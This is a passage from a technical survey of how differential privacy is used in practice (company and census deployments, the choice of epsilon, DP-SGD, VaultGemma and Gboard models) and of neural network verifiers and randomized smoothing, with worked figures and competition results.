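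Even so, very few organizations are known to use differential privacy, and the known deployments are highly concentrated among them. The projects with complete settings on Desfontaines's main list come from nine organizations, and Google alone has nine projects.

Differentially private systems at Apple, Microsoft and Google together draw on data from billions of devices. Apple has added noise to data on iPhones and Macs before collecting it, to learn which emojis are popular and which websites drain the battery. Microsoft has used the same approach to measure how long Windows users spend in particular apps. Google has published statistics on searches and travel, with the noise added centrally.

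But the number of people involved doesn't show how much of their data the guarantee covers. Someone whose iPhone adds noise to a report on emojis has no such protection for most of what apps and websites record about them. As the utility-cost explanation predicts, these firms seem to have chosen tasks that suit the method, where they need only totals, have very many users and can tolerate some error. Differential privacy is thus common in a narrow kind of product statistics at a few very large firms, but rare almost everywhere else.

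The strongest case for differential privacy outside the large technology companies is probably Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, with help from Tumult Labs, now publishes daily counts of visitors to each page by country. Khavkin and Toch report that it has released more than 135 million statistics covering 325 billion page views. Here the guarantee made the published data more useful, because adding noise let the foundation release data it had previously held back.

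### Epsilon in papers and in practice

Academic papers generally use much stronger privacy settings than real systems do. The table converts the median values Khavkin and Toch found into the factor e^ε. The last column gives the greatest certainty, ignoring δ, that an observer could reach from the output about whether Alice's record is in the data, if they started at 50%.

| Setting | Median ε | Largest change in the probability of an output | Greatest certainty, starting from 50 percent |
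|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| Companies | 2.7 | 15 times | 94% |
| Governments and non-profits | 5.8 | 330 times | 99.7% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn far less, but at an ε of 5.8 the theorem alone guarantees very little protection.

The privacy units in the table differ, so its figures don't show that companies protect people better than governments do. Most company figures cover one day or one month of a person's activity, while a census release covers a person once. A company that uses an ε of 2.7 per user per day could reach 81 over a month by simple addition. Desfontaines compares a system with an ε of 0.2 per user per day to one with an ε of 3 per user per month. The first protects any single day better, but its ε adds up to 6 over a month, so the second gives a stronger guarantee for the whole month.

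Experts can even get different values of ε for the same system. Apple's word-suggestion feature has an ε of 8 in the table by Khavkin and Toch and 16 in Desfontaines's list, because a phone can send two reports a day and Desfontaines counts both. A Google paper on travel patterns reported an ε of 0.66 without making clear that the figure covered one trip between two areas in one week. Other researchers pointed out that readers could misinterpret the figure, and the paper's authors then published a clarification.

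Some privacy calculations are also wrong. The energy startup OhmConnect shared electricity data from a random sample of customers, and such sampling strengthens privacy. The technical paper multiplied an ε of 6.8 by the sampling rate of 0.124 and got 0.843. Desfontaines points out that the correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72, which raises the permitted factor, e^ε, from 2.3 to about 112. He isn't sure that even this formula applies, because the sampling may not have been uniform.

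Khavkin and Toch found no stated reason for the choice of ε in 59 percent of the academic papers and a quarter of the company deployments. Fourteen of the 32 companies said they had balanced privacy against accuracy or chosen ε to meet a target for one or the other, and four of the ten governments and non-profits had used such a target. Others copied earlier deployments. Israel's Ministry of Health looked at past releases, decided to stay below 10, and published its dataset of births with an ε of 9.98.

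The value of ε can rise or fall when a method moves from research to product. Microsoft researchers ran most of their tests of a method for suggesting e-mail replies at an ε of 3, but the product used 4, the most that company policy allowed. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33 percent weaker guarantee, which understates the change, because the factor by which one person's data may change the probability of a result rises from 20 to 55. Google tested the system behind Google Trends at an ε of 6 and then used 2 for each query.

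When teams choose ε based on the accuracy they need, it can be hard to tell from the number of deployments how much differential privacy reduces accuracy, because a team that finds the noise too damaging can raise ε instead of abandoning the method.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau was the first organization to deploy differential privacy, in a 2008 map of where people live and work. The largest test of the method so far was the 2020 census, which covers the whole population and helps determine voting district boundaries.

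Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between records at random. Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then found it could reconstruct individual records from the tables it had published. Each table limits what the confidential records could be, so with enough tables about a small area, a computer can rule out nearly every set of records except the true one.

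The U.S. Census Bureau added noise to its 2020 census counts and then processed the results further to make them more useful. It added no noise to the state population totals, which determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

The formal guarantee was weak. The redistricting data had a ρ of 2.63, which the formula above converts to an ε of about 13.6 if δ is one in 100,000, or about 18 if δ is one in 10 billion. Even the lower ε permits a change in one person's record to alter the probability of a published result by a factor of more than 800,000. Later releases added to the total privacy loss, and the most detailed tables on race and ethnicity had a ρ of nearly 20, or an ε of about 50. The Bureau's accounting assumes that one person's record is replaced rather than added or removed, which makes its figures look somewhat worse than those of most other releases.

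Local counts could still be noticeably wrong because the Census Bureau had to divide the privacy budget among a huge number of statistics. If a count that one person can change by 1 received a hundredth of the redistricting budget, its noise would have a standard deviation of about 4.4. An error of that size would be negligible in a city's total but large in a block of 20 people.

The Bureau and its contractors worked hard to limit the damage. Desfontaines's 2022 talk describes the approach that Tumult Labs was developing for one detailed release. The program uses a tenth of the privacy budget for a rough count of each population group, and the rest for a more precise total for small groups and a breakdown by age for large ones. This avoids using the budget on details that noise would obscure. The real version was more complex than this and needed four levels of detail and three thresholds.

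Critics challenged both the accuracy of the data and the need for the noise. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny et al., 2021) studied trial data that the Bureau released before fixing the final settings, and found that the method tended to undercount areas with a mix of races or of party supporters. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2022) argued that random guessing would produce many of the apparent matches in the Bureau's reconstruction attack, so the attack did not demonstrate a realistic threat.

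Desfontaines replies that the Bureau tried several ways to stop reconstruction and that differential privacy kept the data most useful. He concedes that the numbers were less accurate than in 2010, and he thinks openness caused part of the anger because the new method made errors too visible to ignore. He sells consulting on privacy technology and has worked with the Bureau, so he is hardly neutral, but he claims less than one might expect from an advocate. He says the Bureau set its parameters to get the most useful data at an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain a rock-solid proof.

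With an ε above 13, confidence that nobody can recover a person's answers has to come mainly from testing attacks on the published data rather than from the formal guarantee. The mathematics still lets the Bureau track how much each release adds to the risk and publish its method without weakening the protection. The dispute with Ruggles and Van Riper is therefore about whether the original attack justified any loss of accuracy, which the theorem can't settle.

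The experiment has now ended, at least for new releases. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, ordered it and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to stop using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening (publishing broader categories, such as a state instead of a county) and may use suppression (withholding numbers) only as a last resort. The order also seems to rule out older methods that rely on randomness, but leaves the legal duty of confidentiality in place.

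The order gave no reason for the change, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), but Bureau officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, object that the order moves protection back toward the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts expect the Bureau to have trouble publishing useful figures on local areas and small groups without exposing people's information. The order has already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* by APDU, a data users'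 association.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was about to start adding noise to its statistics but switched to aggregation and rounding, which it says allows it to publish more data. The same approach may not work for the census, because the BEA was protecting companies' survey answers, while the Census Bureau has to publish figures for very small places.

The history fits two of the candidate explanations. A legal duty led the Bureau to adopt an expensive method, which is consistent with incentives driving adoption. The later opposition was about accuracy and trust. Difficulty of use can't have been decisive, since the Bureau had its own specialists and could hire more.

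### Why other organizations hold back

Most organizations have neither the Census Bureau's specialists nor Apple's user numbers. For *Lessons Learned*, Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 privacy practitioners at nine major companies that did not use differential privacy. Analysts there went through long approval processes to get sensitive data, and once they had it, little except weakly enforced policies prevented misuse. Garrido and colleagues argue that differential privacy could help with both problems by letting analysts explore data through noisy answers before getting full access. If they are right, these companies had a use for the guarantee, which is evidence against the idea that differential privacy is little used simply because its guarantee doesn't match what organizations need. But the interviews can't show whether the analysts would have accepted noisy answers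 in exchange for a shorter wait.

For *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), Sarathy, Song and colleagues watched 19 data practitioners, none of them experts in differential privacy, use a prototype to release differentially private statistics. The practitioners had difficulties at every stage. Analysts ordinarily begin by looking at the records to find typing errors, missing values and outliers. Under differential privacy, they may have no access to the raw data, and every noisy query uses up part of the privacy budget.

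Suppose an analyst wants the average income of a group of known size. One billionaire could greatly change the total, so the analyst has to set a cap on each income before the software can calculate how much noise to add. With a cap of $1 million and an ε of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about $1.4 million. This puts the average off by around $1,400 for a group of 1,000 people, which may be acceptable, but by around $71,000 for a group of 20, which makes the result useless.

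An expert would probably suggest a lower cap. A cap of $200,000 reduces the error for the group of 20 to about $14,000, although the program then counts anyone who earns more as earning $200,000. The lower cap removes four-fifths of the noise, and the rest is needed to protect people in such a small group. But choosing a good cap without seeing the incomes takes some skill.

Better software should help with errors that come from inexperience. Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, gave 24 US practitioners tasks in four free Python libraries: DiffPrivLib, Tumult Analytics, PipelineDP and OpenDP. Success depended heavily on the design of the commands and the quality of the documentation, and people who completed more of the tasks were more satisfied with their library. Using the tools also seemed to help newcomers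 understand differential privacy. These results are encouraging, but participants in such a study don't have to persuade a manager to release noisy figures or justify their choice of ε to a lawyer.

*SoK: Usability Studies in Differential Privacy* (2025) reviews this literature and finds that people have difficulty using the tools and explaining what the parameters mean. A library can offer a default ε, but someone still has to explain to patients or customers why that value is acceptable. Dwork said in Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* that general audiences always ask first how to choose ε, although she considers the choice a policy decision. The registry may make the choice easier, and participants in the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues expected it to help them make their case to legal teams. They also worried that popular but poor choices could become the standard.

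Desfontaines said in 2022 that clients of Tumult Labs constantly made reasonable requests that turned out to be open research problems. For example, an analyst may need a margin of error for a median, but this was still hard to provide at the time, and simplifying a library's existing commands would not have helped.

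## Training models with differential privacy

A trained model, like a published statistic, can sometimes reveal the personal data behind it. Training uses that data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. A language model may, for example, complete a private e-mail from its training data word for word when given the opening. The standard protection is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Engineers can now apply it to a model with a billion parameters, but such a model performs far worse than one trained without DP-SGD. The best-documented products that rely on private training use models about a hundred times smaller.

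### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeats a small correction many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its errors on the batch. It then moves every parameter slightly in that direction. DP-SGD alters the correction so that no single example can have much effect on it:

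1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every training example the same small chance of inclusion. An attacker can't tell which examples took part, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training needs only the batch average, so this step takes extra memory and time.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
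4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average.
6. It adds the privacy loss from this step to a running account.

Clipping determines how much noise is needed, just as the cap on incomes does for a private average. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B the batch size and σ the noise level, the noisy average is

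(1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σ/B) · N(0, I),

where N(0, I) is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution.

Adding up the ε values of 100,000 steps would give a total too large to be useful. Privacy accounting software calculates a much smaller total by tracking the whole range of possible privacy losses and including the privacy gained from choosing batches at random. Developers can also choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and have the software calculate the smallest amount of noise that meets the target.

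### Why private training favors huge batches and small models

The noise in the total doesn't grow with the batch, so a larger batch reduces the noise in the average. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's billion-parameter language model of the same name, gives a σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 examples. With a clipping limit of 1, the noise on each parameter was about 1.2 millionths. Over a billion parameters, this produces a noise vector with a length of about 0.04, while the average gradient can have a length of up to 1. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise vector would have a length of about 19.

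A smaller model helps because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Training can still succeed when the noise is longer than the gradient, since the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out. But training then takes more steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

Large models are also harder to tune. Developers usually find a good learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the standard way of doing this fails under differential privacy. When a network's layers become four times as wide, the useful part of each update shrinks by half relative to the noise, so no single learning rate suits both models. Adding noise to the small model until its ratio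 of useful update to noise matched the large model's solved this in the paper's tests on image classifiers and the language model GPT-2.

Computing power is limited, so a developer who wants a bigger batch has to accept a smaller model or fewer steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. With 10²² arithmetic operations available for training, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. For an ε between 1 and 10, they found that training on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter typically worked well,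 compared with the usual advice of about 20.

More computing power helps only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the gains stopped at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further gains would require more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. Even at an ε of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to learn whether a record was in the data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters followed a pattern closer to the one at an ε of 1 than to the one without privacy.

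These experiments all used batches of 1,024, and McKenna and colleagues inferred the effect of larger batches from the noise ratio. This large extrapolation seems to have been sound. Google planned VaultGemma with a refined version of the same method, and the predicted error was within 1 percent of the actual error.

### VaultGemma and the price of private pretraining

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialized chips. For every update to the model, each chip processed 64 successive batches of four 1,024-token sequences.

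Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion token positions. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, so each token was used about four times on average. According to the Gemma 3 technical report, Google trained Gemma 3 1B, the ordinary model of the same size, on 2 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma processed roughly 27 times as much text. By the 20-token rule, the computing power used to train VaultGemma would have suited an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters.

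The technical report compares the result with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

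In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the private model performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On HellaSwag, where random guessing would score 25 percent, it scores lower than even GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data.

The biggest loss is in factual knowledge, as one would expect from a method that limits the influence of every passage. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles on science topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The real articles supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3 percent of those from Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the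 same data but twice as large. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although it predates the articles.

They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or below it learned none of the facts. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency, but stronger privacy clearly made facts harder to learn. A privately trained model also tends to state something false when it has failed to learn a fact.

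No stronger model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026, a year after its release.

### What counts as one unit of text

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, nominally a much stronger guarantee than the 2020 census had. But the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that protecting whole users would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom, but this is rarely possible with web text.

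A person's details can occur in more than one sequence. A long document fills several sequences, and a phone number may be on dozens of web pages. Google also deliberately repeated some documents in the training mixture by sampling some sources more heavily than others. A document could appear up to seven times, although those from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

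By a standard result called group privacy, the protection weakens as the number of copies of a passage grows. Removing each copy can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all k copies can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The allowance δ also grows, to at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. The table shows these bounds for VaultGemma.

| Copies of a passage | ε for all copies together | Largest change in the probability of an output | δ |
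|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.0000000001 |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | 0.00000002 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 0.000002 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.0001 |

These are upper limits, and a more careful calculation would lower them somewhat. Still, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a passage with seven copies.

This explains two seemingly contradictory test results. Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. It detected no memorization, even when it allowed small differences. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) reports almost the same test, run in 2026 on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared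 with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 percent.

Both results are consistent with the guarantee. Most of Google's random samples were probably rare passages, which the guarantee covers well, while Diwan and colleagues searched for common ones. Their count of five comes from the Pile, however, and nobody outside Google knows how often the passages occurred in VaultGemma's training data. The difference of about 30 percent from Gemma 2 2B also doesn't isolate the effect of DP-SGD, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma and larger models memorize more.

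The paper also describes sending the model 200 prompts that asked for contact details for common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't prove memorization, because the details couldn't be checked against the training data.

### Keyboard models

The largest known use of private training is in Google's keyboard, Gboard, where small language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Google trains them on what people type, which can be very sensitive. To protect this text, it at first relied on federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update to a shared model and sends only the update. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that someone who sees the updates can recover the words a person typed with high accuracy, and often their order.

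Google has since added formal guarantees to Gboard's language models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models, with 2.4 million to 6.4 million parameters. DP-SGD was unsuitable because the privacy guarantee it can prove depends heavily on choosing participants at random, and a phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered network. Google instead used DP-FTRL, a related method that adds noise to the running total of all updates and limits how often each phone can contribute. About 6,500 phones took part in each round of training.

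*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than 30 such models in over 15 countries by early 2024, with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and a δ of one in 10 billion. The privacy unit here is a user, so these values give a much stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's ε of 2, which applies to a sequence. For Brazilian Portuguese, Google got ε below 1 by using over 12,000 phones per round and letting each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In tests with real users, the private models did about as well as earlier ones without privacy, or clearly better than the non-neural models they replaced. Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model that it trains on user data.

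The newest version moves most of the work to servers. Phones upload encrypted text, and only a published program running in sealed hardware can decrypt it. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared an English model from this system with the existing model, using 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The privacy loss ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which the researchers call a threefold smaller privacy budget. At a δ of one in 10 billion, this converts to a fall in ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

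Keyboard models are unusually well suited to training with differential privacy. If each parameter gets the same amount of noise, a model with 6.4 million parameters gets about a twelfth as much total noise as one with a billion. Batches can also be large, because Google estimated that the group of phones for each model numbered between 0.8 million and 16.6 million. A keyboard mostly needs to predict common phrases and shouldn't suggest a stranger's address, so failing to learn rare text does little harm.

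Google also had rare expertise. The team behind the 2023 models included inventors of DP-FTRL, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary company could do the same. A survey of collaborative learning, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), lists large deployments at Google, Apple and Microsoft. But the Microsoft work it cites is the 2017 system for collecting Windows usage statistics, which doesn't train a language model.

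### Private fine-tuning and what companies use instead

It is cheaper for a company to use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, when it adapts a model that someone else trained without DP-SGD to its own records. The model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, and the company may need to adjust only a small set of added parameters, which keeps the noise down. Google is promoting this approach to businesses. The conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presented the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for protecting a company's fine-tuning data from extraction.

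The VaultGemma report objects that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. A model may have memorized personal details from the web during pretraining, and fine-tuning doesn't erase them, so calling the result "private" can give a false sense of security. The same is true of the Gboard models, which start from public web pages. This matters less to a hospital that mainly needs to protect its own patients, because private fine-tuning can protect them if the privacy unit is a patient rather than a passage of text.

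Small datasets are a more practical obstacle. *PE-SGD* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that DP-SGD performs significantly worse when private data are limited, and few companies have as many records as Google has keyboard users. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on recent AI topics absent from its earlier training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims on those topics from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With differential privacy at an ε of 8, the share was 31.6 percent, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. A company would therefore gain little from using this method to train a model on the details of its own products.

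Companies have other ways to protect data, though none gives a formal guarantee about what the trained model can reveal. They filter out personal information before training, delete duplicate documents, and promise in contracts not to train on business customers' data. Google also filtered VaultGemma's training data. Such measures can work fairly well. In Google's tests, changes in design and training reduced memorization from one generation of ordinary Gemma models to the next, without differential privacy.

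Deduplication especially weakens the case for a guarantee that covers single sequences. Diwan and colleagues point out that models almost never memorize text that occurs only once, even without DP-SGD. The guarantee is therefore strongest for text that models are already unlikely to copy verbatim, and weakest for the repeated text they do memorize. Removing the repeats addresses the main danger with far smaller drawbacks. The two methods also work well together, since a passage reduced to one copy gets the full protection of an ε of 2.

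Business customers may worry more about the AI provider reading their data than about a model revealing it to strangers. In September 2026 the AI company Cohere began offering a service that keeps customers' data encrypted even while a model processes it, so that Cohere can't read it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). DP-SGD wouldn't prevent the provider from reading the data, because whoever runs the training normally sees all of it. DP-SGD is also irrelevant if the provider never trains on a customer's data.

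## Neural network verifiers and certified robustness

A neural network verifier can check a finished network without changing it, whereas differential privacy has to be part of a model's training. The best verifiers now settle most questions about small networks within minutes. But the best-documented industrial cases are still trials and prototypes, and nobody knows how to state formally the most important property of networks that recognize objects in images.

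### How a verifier works

The user supplies a specification, which consists of a region X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the network's output is in Y for every input in X. In the earlier example of a handwritten seven, X is the set of images within one shade of the original, and Y is the set of outputs in which "seven" has the highest score.

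A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, most often ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest verification method calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. This is fast, but the limits can be far too loose because the calculation ignores that all the neurons depend on the same input.

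A simple network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. But each neuron can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a method that treats them separately has to allow for one being 0 while the other is 1. It can therefore show only that the output is between −1 and 1, which isn't enough to prove that the output stays below 0.5.

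Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. If the output is one ReLU(x) minus another, it is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by the same reasoning, at least −1/2. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 would raise the upper limit to 1, so leading verifiers adjust such slopes automatically to get the tightest limits.

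The verifier removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at 0, where ReLU bends. If x is negative, both neurons return 0. If x is positive, both return x, and x − x is 0. Neither half needs an approximation, so this proves that the output is always 0. The proof needs both techniques, because a method that split the problem but ignored the shared input would still get limits of −1 and 1 for positive x.

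On a larger network, the program calculates limits on the output and stops if they are tight enough. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats this on each. This method, called branch and bound, can settle any such question about a ReLU network with unlimited time, apart from rounding errors. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample first, because finding one settles the question immediately.

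Every split can double the number of cases, so 50 uncertain neurons could produce more than a thousand trillion cases. Good limits rule out most cases early, but no known method does so for every network, because a network can encode a hard logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small networks. Each network gives a particular output only if some combination of values makes its formula true. Proving that a network never gives that output can mean ruling out 2^100 combinations.

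This puzzle, Boolean satisfiability, is the standard example of a problem that computer scientists believe no method can solve quickly in every case. A verifier that was fast on every network would provide such a method. But four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical running times.

### Certifying an answer by majority vote

Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee without analyzing the inside of the network. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the original image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

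Suppose the noise on each color value has a standard deviation of σ, and the network gives the winning answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, that share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The winning answer keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever r is less than

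σΦ⁻¹(p).

With a σ of 0.5 and a p of 0.99, this certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 such values. A radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change all of them by about three-quarters of a step on a 256-shade scale, but not turn a single black pixel white, which is a distance of 1.73.

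Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if every copy in the sample gets the same answer, it takes 688 runs to be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved the formula for the radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), used about 100,000 runs per image, compared with one run for an ordinary answer.

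Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their version of ordinary smoothing runs the model 50 times to choose an answer and 1,950 times to certify it. The new method replaces the 1,950 runs with a rule that needs only one, such as approving an answer when the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of images so that wrong approvals stay rare. The table gives their results for a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

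| Method | Runs per image | Images certified | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70% | Each certified image |
| Simple rule alone | 51 | 56% | The average over many images |
| Simple rule, then smoothing for the images it rejects | 829 | 72% | The average over many images |

The savings come from accepting a weaker guarantee. The simple rule may approve up to 5 percent of future images, on average, even though an attacker has changed the answer. The proof also assumes that the original images come from the same population as the sample. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter may break that assumption by looking for one where the rule fails.

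### What the tools can prove

Researchers have held a competition for neural network verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, and each test case consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The competition is growing, and in 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

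The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged less than two and a half minutes. A deliberately basic tool, which looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting a case into subcases, settled 1,551.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 cases. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and the organizers found no incorrect answers from it. One of them, Stanley Bak, had already written a verifier called nnenum, so this doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But nnenum also took part, and it came eleventh. Writing a strong verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, so a shortage of good tools is a less likely explanation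 for low use.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit per case | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
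| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classification of small photos into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classification of large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, dates from 2014, and some of its 18 cases allow only a single pixel to change. VaultGemma has about seven times as many parameters and is small for a language model. The gap between the competition's networks and those in use is much wider for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The competition's transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, yet the winning verifier failed to settle more than a third of their cases.

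Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Any false proofs among them would be hard to detect, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. On other benchmarks, the organizers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample.

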